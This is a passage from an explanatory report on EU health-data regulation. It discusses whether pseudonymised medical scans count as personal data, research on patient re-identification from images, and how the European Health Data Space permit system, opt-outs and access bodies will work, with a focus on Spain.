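In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. This would have given EUCAIM's model a much firmer basis.

The EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion opposing the change, which would turn the ruling into a general rule, partly because of its effect on pseudonymised data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

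Member states took the same side. A Council draft of 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The digital-rights group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) took the other side, arguing that the regulators had turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemption just as narrowly. Martínez's view of the regulators is similar.

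The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation and safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. White noted the next day that Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text.

The Court's ruling still applies if the definition is kept. France made this point in its March 2026 comments, collected in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), welcoming the present definition "as interpreted" in the Court's most recent case law. Martínez can still rely on EDPS v SRB, but he has to show for each type of user that identification is not reasonably likely.

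### Can a scan identify a patient?

The most direct evidence in his favour comes from a contest run by Catalán Flores, Gómez-Rico Junquero and Jiménez Gómez and reported in *Scientific Data* in 2026. The organisers pseudonymised 38 imaging studies from several European hospitals with the methods of CHAIMELEON and ProCancer-I, a prostate-cancer project. They gave the studies to 68 participants and offered money to anyone who could identify the patients. Nobody succeeded, although the contest exposed minor weaknesses in free-text fields and 3D reconstructions.

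The result is encouraging, but with no successes in 38 studies, the usual statistical bound means the true success rate could still be up to about 8%, even for attackers with the same skill and information. The authors call the method pseudonymisation and write that no standard method guarantees irreversible anonymisation of such files. Some of them are from Martínez's university and the Valencian hospital that employs two of his co-authors.

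Human memory seems to pose little danger. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, a study in the German university-hospital network, Fink, Romer and colleagues showed radiologists chest X-rays and then, at least a day later, a second set in which half the images were repeats. The radiologists recognised 50.0% of the repeated images but also thought they recognised 20.2% of the new ones. They recalled a correct identifier in only 1.3% of cases, even though the conditions were chosen to favour memory.

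Software is a more serious threat. In *MirrorNet*, Simkó (2026) trained a pair of linked neural networks to translate between medical scans and photograph-like images that identify the patient. The system produced a recognisable likeness from a scan not used in training. Simkó concludes that hospitals should treat scans as biometric data, like fingerprints, even after removing the names. The reported error, 0.163, measures how far the reconstructed image differs from the real one, not how often an attacker could identify the patient. An attacker would also need photographs for comparison, but removing a file's metadata does not prevent this kind of attack.

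Chest X-rays raise a similar problem. *LAPIS* (2026) starts from the finding that the anatomy itself can identify a patient, so anonymisation has to change the image. Its method replaces the part of the image's internal representation that carries identity with another patient's. This makes images harder to link but detectably reduces their clinical value. The paper also criticises the usual privacy tests, which often rely on attackers who have never trained on anonymised images. A low success rate may then show only that the images are unfamiliar to the attackers. The same doubt applies to re-identification contests whose entrants had no chance to practise on the altered files.

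EUCAIM's closed environment is a reasonable response to these attacks, because users who cannot take scans out cannot easily compare them with outside photographs. Its claim to anonymity therefore depends on the controls always working. Martínez Martínez and colleagues warn that federated processing is only as good as its weakest link, and they mention hospitals with little IT capacity. If scans leak from one of them, nobody can get them back, and they may be personal data in the hands of whoever has them. A trained model can also carry information about patients out of the environment. The EDPB held in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it is insignificant.

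Rare diseases make patients easier to identify, even without image analysis. In *Anonymous?*, Johnson and Henne invent a 33-year-old prostate-cancer patient known only by his age, weight, a blood-test value and a tumour grade, and ask whether the data are anonymous. Prostate cancer is so unusual at that age that a colleague or neighbour might identify him from these details alone. EUCAIM's founders present research on rare childhood cancers as one of its main benefits, because no single hospital has enough cases, but these are also the patients whom a few clinical details are most likely to identify. An average risk score for a large dataset could hide the higher risk to these patients.

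### What patients lose

If EUCAIM is wrong about anonymity, patients suffer much of the harm. The GDPR gives people rights to see their data, object to some uses and have data erased, but only while the data are personal. Patients keep these rights against the hospital for the original record, but they have none against a research team that holds "anonymous" data. The team also has no GDPR duty to report a leak. In the handbook, hospitals are asked to document the limits of patients' consent and any objections to reuse before they share a dataset, which reduces the harm somewhat.

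EUCAIM could instead call the scans pseudonymised and keep all its technical controls. Patients would keep their rights, subject to the exceptions for research, and the law would still cover the data if someone misjudged whether patients could be identified. Martínez and his co-authors object that most countries require explicit consent for research with pseudonymised data. That is overstated, given the French and Finnish rules, but a project with hospitals in many countries does face different rules in each. Calling the data anonymous avoids that problem for data users but helps the hospitals less, because they still need their own legal basis. The EHDS will offer a common route for pseudonymised data, and once it applies, EUCAIM will have much less reason to insist that its scans are anonymous.

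## What does he expect from the European Health Data Space?

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will let researchers and companies apply to a national authority, the health data access body, for patients' data from anywhere in the EU. Once that body grants a permit, hospitals and other data holders will have to supply the data, so they will no longer be able to refuse out of caution. Martínez thinks Spain is better placed than most countries to benefit, but warns that it could waste this advantage.

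### From the catalogue to the published results

The European Union's Regulation 2025/327 sets out the procedure that would apply if, for example, a company in Lyon wanted to train a tumour-detection model on scans from hospitals in Spain and Portugal.

The company starts with the catalogue. Each hospital describes its datasets to its national access body and checks the descriptions at least once a year. The access bodies publish them, and the Commission links the national catalogues in a European one. Datasets that received public funding must carry a quality label, which covers, for example, how complete the data are and how well they represent the population.

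The company then files one application for both countries. It names everyone who would see the scans and explains its purpose, the expected benefit, its safeguards and how long it needs the data. It receives anonymised data unless it can show that it needs pseudonymised data. In that case it must also explain its legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

Each country's access body decides on applications for that country's data. It checks that the data are necessary for a permitted purpose, that the company has the right expertise and that the safeguards are adequate. It has three months to decide after receiving a complete application, and can take three more. If the application fails but anonymous statistics would answer the question, the body can offer those instead.

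A permit lists the data, the purpose, the authorised people and the fees. It lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. Once the permit is issued, the hospitals have three months to deliver the scans, or six in justified cases, and the access body normally makes them available within another two. The company could wait eight months from its complete application, or fourteen if the permit decision and the delivery both take the extra time allowed.

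The company trains the model in a secure processing environment, from which it can download only non-personal data. The access body reviews each download, and should therefore block a trained model from which someone could extract patients' data. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. If it finds a tumour that the hospital missed, it tells the access body, which alerts the hospital. The hospital then informs the patient or the patient's doctor, as national law provides, unless the patient has asked not to know.

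A hospital with its own secure environment and enough expertise can apply to become a "trusted" data holder. It then assesses requests for its own data and proposes a decision, but the access body has the final say.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

Under Article 53, only public bodies and those working for them can use data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Anyone can apply to use data for teaching, scientific research or improving care. Research includes developing products and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", but it must contribute to public health or the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company developing a tumour detector would easily meet these conditions, but one that wanted medical records to make a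 general chatbot more fluent would struggle to.

The EHDS is more favourable to companies than the EDPB's 2026 draft on research, which Martínez criticised because its criteria describe university work. The EHDS gives him much of what he asked the EDPB for, but a company seeking pseudonymised data still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

Article 54 prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm people, including decisions about jobs, insurance and credit. It also bans using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or goods designed to be addictive. A company that breaks these rules, or tries to re-identify patients, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

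These rules partly address de Lecuona's concern about banks and other commercial sponsors. A bank could still apply to fund health research, but it could not use the data to set the terms of a loan. The regulation does less about who profits. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available, so a public hospital cannot use them to claim a share of the profits from a successful product.

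### The right to opt out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can later reverse that choice. Once a patient opts out, new permits cannot cover data that identify them. Permits that the access body has already issued remain valid, so a project could keep using the patient's scans for years. A hospital also doesn't have to re-identify data just to find the records of someone who has opted out.

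National law can allow public bodies with public-health duties, and organisations that carry out such duties for them, to use a person's data despite an opt-out. They must need the data for one of the three reserved purposes or for research of important public interest, and have no other timely and effective way to get them. Spain therefore still has to decide how strong the right to opt out will be in practice.

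### When the rules start

The regulation entered into force in March 2025. By 26 March 2027, countries must name their access bodies and the Commission must set the technical requirements for secure processing environments. Most of the regulation's rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, but they apply to genetic and other molecular data, clinical-trial data, research cohorts and data on social and environmental influences on health only from 26 March 2031.

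For research, hospital scans in patients' electronic records come under the 2029 date. The 2031 date that official summaries give for medical images applies to doctors exchanging records to treat a patient.

### Spain's advantage and how it could lose it

Martínez's February 2026 article for datos.gob.es lists Spain's strengths. Its public health system links primary care, specialists and hospitals, while reimbursement-based systems may divide care among many providers. Its institutions have years of experience with additional provision 17, and they follow a national security scheme that he considers fully consistent with the EHDS requirements for secure environments. This last claim is premature because the Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed requirements.

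In his 2024 article for datos.gob.es, he asked whether Spain's lead in digitisation could also be its "Achilles' heel". Once Spanish institutions publish their catalogues, requests from other countries could multiply. New companies would apply too, because the EHDS permits so many uses. He also asked whether the existing systems had the capacity, security and compatibility to cope.

The final regulation makes this question more pressing. If a hospital misses the deadline for supplying data, the access body can fine it for each day of delay, although each country decides how far fines apply to public bodies. Hospitals with large, well-digitised archives will probably receive the most requests. They can recover their preparation costs through the fees, but finding or training staff who know how to prepare the data takes time.

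Martínez expects cataloguing to be one of the main difficulties. Two hospitals may record the same diagnosis in different ways, so someone has to convert their records to shared standards, check them and describe them in a form that outsiders can search. He calls this work a precondition for taking part. The small, separate university systems he criticised make it harder, because each team may have organised its data differently.

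He also worries about small companies, which must deal with the GDPR, the AI Act and the EHDS at once, with resources he considers "notably limited". In 2024 he wrote that access bodies should support applicants as well as issue permits. Under the regulation, access bodies prepare data and provide the secure environment, and countries may reduce fees for very small firms and university researchers, but access bodies are not obliged to help a start-up design its compliance. EUCAIM is one model for such support, since it trains its users and runs much of the legal framework centrally.

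The legal advantage he sees in provision 17 will also weaken. From 2029 every EU country will have the permit system, and Spain will have to compete on the quality of its data.

### How far has Spain got?

Spain's National Health Data Space (ENDS, from its Spanish initials) is an early test of these expectations. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Presentation of the National Health Data Space* (2026) describes it as a network of independent platforms, including those of the regional health services, that exchange data through common protocols. According to the presentation, each member keeps custody of its data, a committee of the national health system approves each use, and researchers work in a secure environment.

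The portal opened in February 2026 and listed more than 330 datasets by August (datos.gob.es, 2026). To join, a data holder fills in a form, signs an agreement and describes its dataset for the catalogue, according to the ENDS guide. The network is also adding national collections. BOE's *Resolución de 2 de diciembre de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025) published an agreement to add the medicines agency's database for studying drug effects.

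This is good progress three years before the main deadline, and it supports Martínez's view that Spain has a head start. But 330 is the number of catalogue entries, and it doesn't show how many datasets are ready for analysis or how many researchers have used them.

The August article also qualifies his description of the system as integrated. It summarises a report that puts governance first among five priorities for 2029, because Spain has yet to settle which decisions belong to the state and which to the regions. Data must also move between regions, and between public and private providers, without changing meaning. Care may be well integrated within each region, but an applicant who wants data from the whole country needs the regions to work together.

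### Data donors and consent fatigue

In 2020, Martínez Martínez proposed a "data donor" plan that would start with trials in hospitals in several Spanish regions or European countries. He suggested sending patients a link on their phones and also having volunteers, such as health-science students, ask for consent as people left the consulting room.

When Martínez Martínez called consent for every use "emotionally impossible" in 2024, he was mostly objecting to asking donors again for every study. He wanted them to agree once to a broad area of research.

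He seems to have become more pessimistic about how many people would take part. In 2020 he thought phones made it easy to ask patients, but in a 2024 talk he predicted that "click fatigue" would make data altruism extremely difficult, except among patients closely involved in research. Data altruism is the EU's term for voluntarily sharing data for the general interest, which would include his donors. He may have meant only schemes that ask repeatedly. In the same talk, he still counted data altruism organisations among the possible hosts of secure data spaces.

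The EHDS avoids click fatigue because patients only have to act if they want to opt out. But it gives up part of what Martínez valued in his donor plan, in which patients would learn about the research before deciding. Under the EHDS, access bodies publish who has received data and why. Patients have to look for this information themselves, and many will not know that their data can be reused unless they opt out.

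A donor plan could still be useful alongside the permit system. It would suit long-term studies that need to contact patients again, and people who want to contribute more than their hospital records. The regulation also lets countries adopt stricter safeguards for genetic data, biobanks and wellness apps, perhaps including consent. Spain could ask for broad consent in those areas without requiring it for every study of ordinary records.

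### Who is responsible for what?

Martínez treats the EHDS, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act as one set of requirements, which he divides between the organisation that supplies the data and the one that applies to use them. His 2024 talk was based on the draft EHDS regulation, but the division still works under the final text. For the company in Lyon and the hospitals that supply its scans, the main duties are as follows:

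| Law | Hospital (data holder) | AI developer (data user) |
|---|---|---|
| EHDS | Describe its datasets, supply data on time and respect opt-outs | Obtain a permit, keep to its purpose, never re-identify patients and publish results |
| GDPR | Show that it collected the data lawfully, and answer for handing them to the access body | Have a legal basis for the analysis and answer for what happens during it |
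| AI Act | No high-risk duties merely for supplying data, but some if it later uses the finished tool on patients | Manage risks, check the training data, document the system and allow for human oversight |

The access body is responsible under the GDPR for its own work, such as preparing the data. During the analysis it acts on the developer's behalf, so the permit does not relieve the developer of responsibility. Martínez adds that developers who bring their own datasets into the environment must make sure those comply with the GDPR too. Many will also have to follow the EU's rules on medical devices.

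The laws overlap most usefully on data quality. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data. Under the EHDS regulation, the Commission must take this requirement into account when it designs the quality label. If the label works, a developer can see before applying for access that a dataset contains, for example, few scans of older women. The developer must still test the model, since a good label does not guarantee that the model works equally well for everyone.

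Since Martínez's talk, the European Union has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices, a one-year delay according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The law firm adds that the Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device rules.

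The AI Act's rules for medical devices will therefore apply about eight months before the first EHDS permits. Martínez advises developers who plan to use EHDS data to prepare for both from the start. Developers have little official guidance so far. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help them show that high-risk systems comply with the Act.

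### Will access bodies be able to refuse?

Spain's national bioethics committee, whose members include the legal scholar Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, examined the Commission's draft in a report (Comité de Bioética de España, 2023). It supported secondary use on ethical grounds, arguing that life in a community is cooperative. But it wanted ethics experts and a data protection officer to advise access bodies on permits.

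The committee found two gaps in supervision. A researcher who wanted data from only one hospital could have applied directly to that hospital, without the access body deciding first. Public bodies would not have needed a permit. The final regulation closes both gaps. Even a trusted hospital can only propose a decision, and public bodies need a permit, although they can get one through a faster procedure.

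The committee's main request remains open, because the regulation leaves it to each country whether to require an ethical assessment. Spain already requires an ethics report before researchers use pseudonymised data, and it could bring ethics committees into its access body. Training these committees and the access body's staff in data protection and AI, as Martínez proposes, would make such a review more useful. His proposal wouldn't help with uses outside research, such as official statistics. The committee thought access bodies should take particular care with those uses if no other ethics review exists.

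Paul Quinn, a specialist in health-data law at VUB, has asked whether access bodies will become rubber stamps. The danger is real because an access body must grant a permit when an application meets the conditions, must decide by a deadline, and may receive far more applications than its staff can examine closely. Haste could lead to the kind of superficial approvals that de Lecuona reports from ethics committees.

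The final text gives access bodies more room to refuse applications than the Commission's 2022 draft did. Under the draft, an applicant would have received a permit automatically if the body missed its deadline. Access bodies must now refuse any application that does not meet the requirements, and publish each decision with reasons for any refusal. They can also revoke permits and exclude users for up to five years. Every two years they must report how many permits they issued and refused, which would make it easier to spot a body that approves everything.

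Martínez's emphasis on documentary evidence would give reviewers something concrete to check, because applicants would have to prove that their safeguards work and hospitals would have to prove that they collected the data lawfully. His proposals do less to protect the reviewers' independence. An access body that helps a start-up prepare its application may find it harder to reject it. The regulation requires access bodies to prevent conflicts of interest between their tasks, so Spain could offer the support he wants through a separate team that takes no part in the decision.
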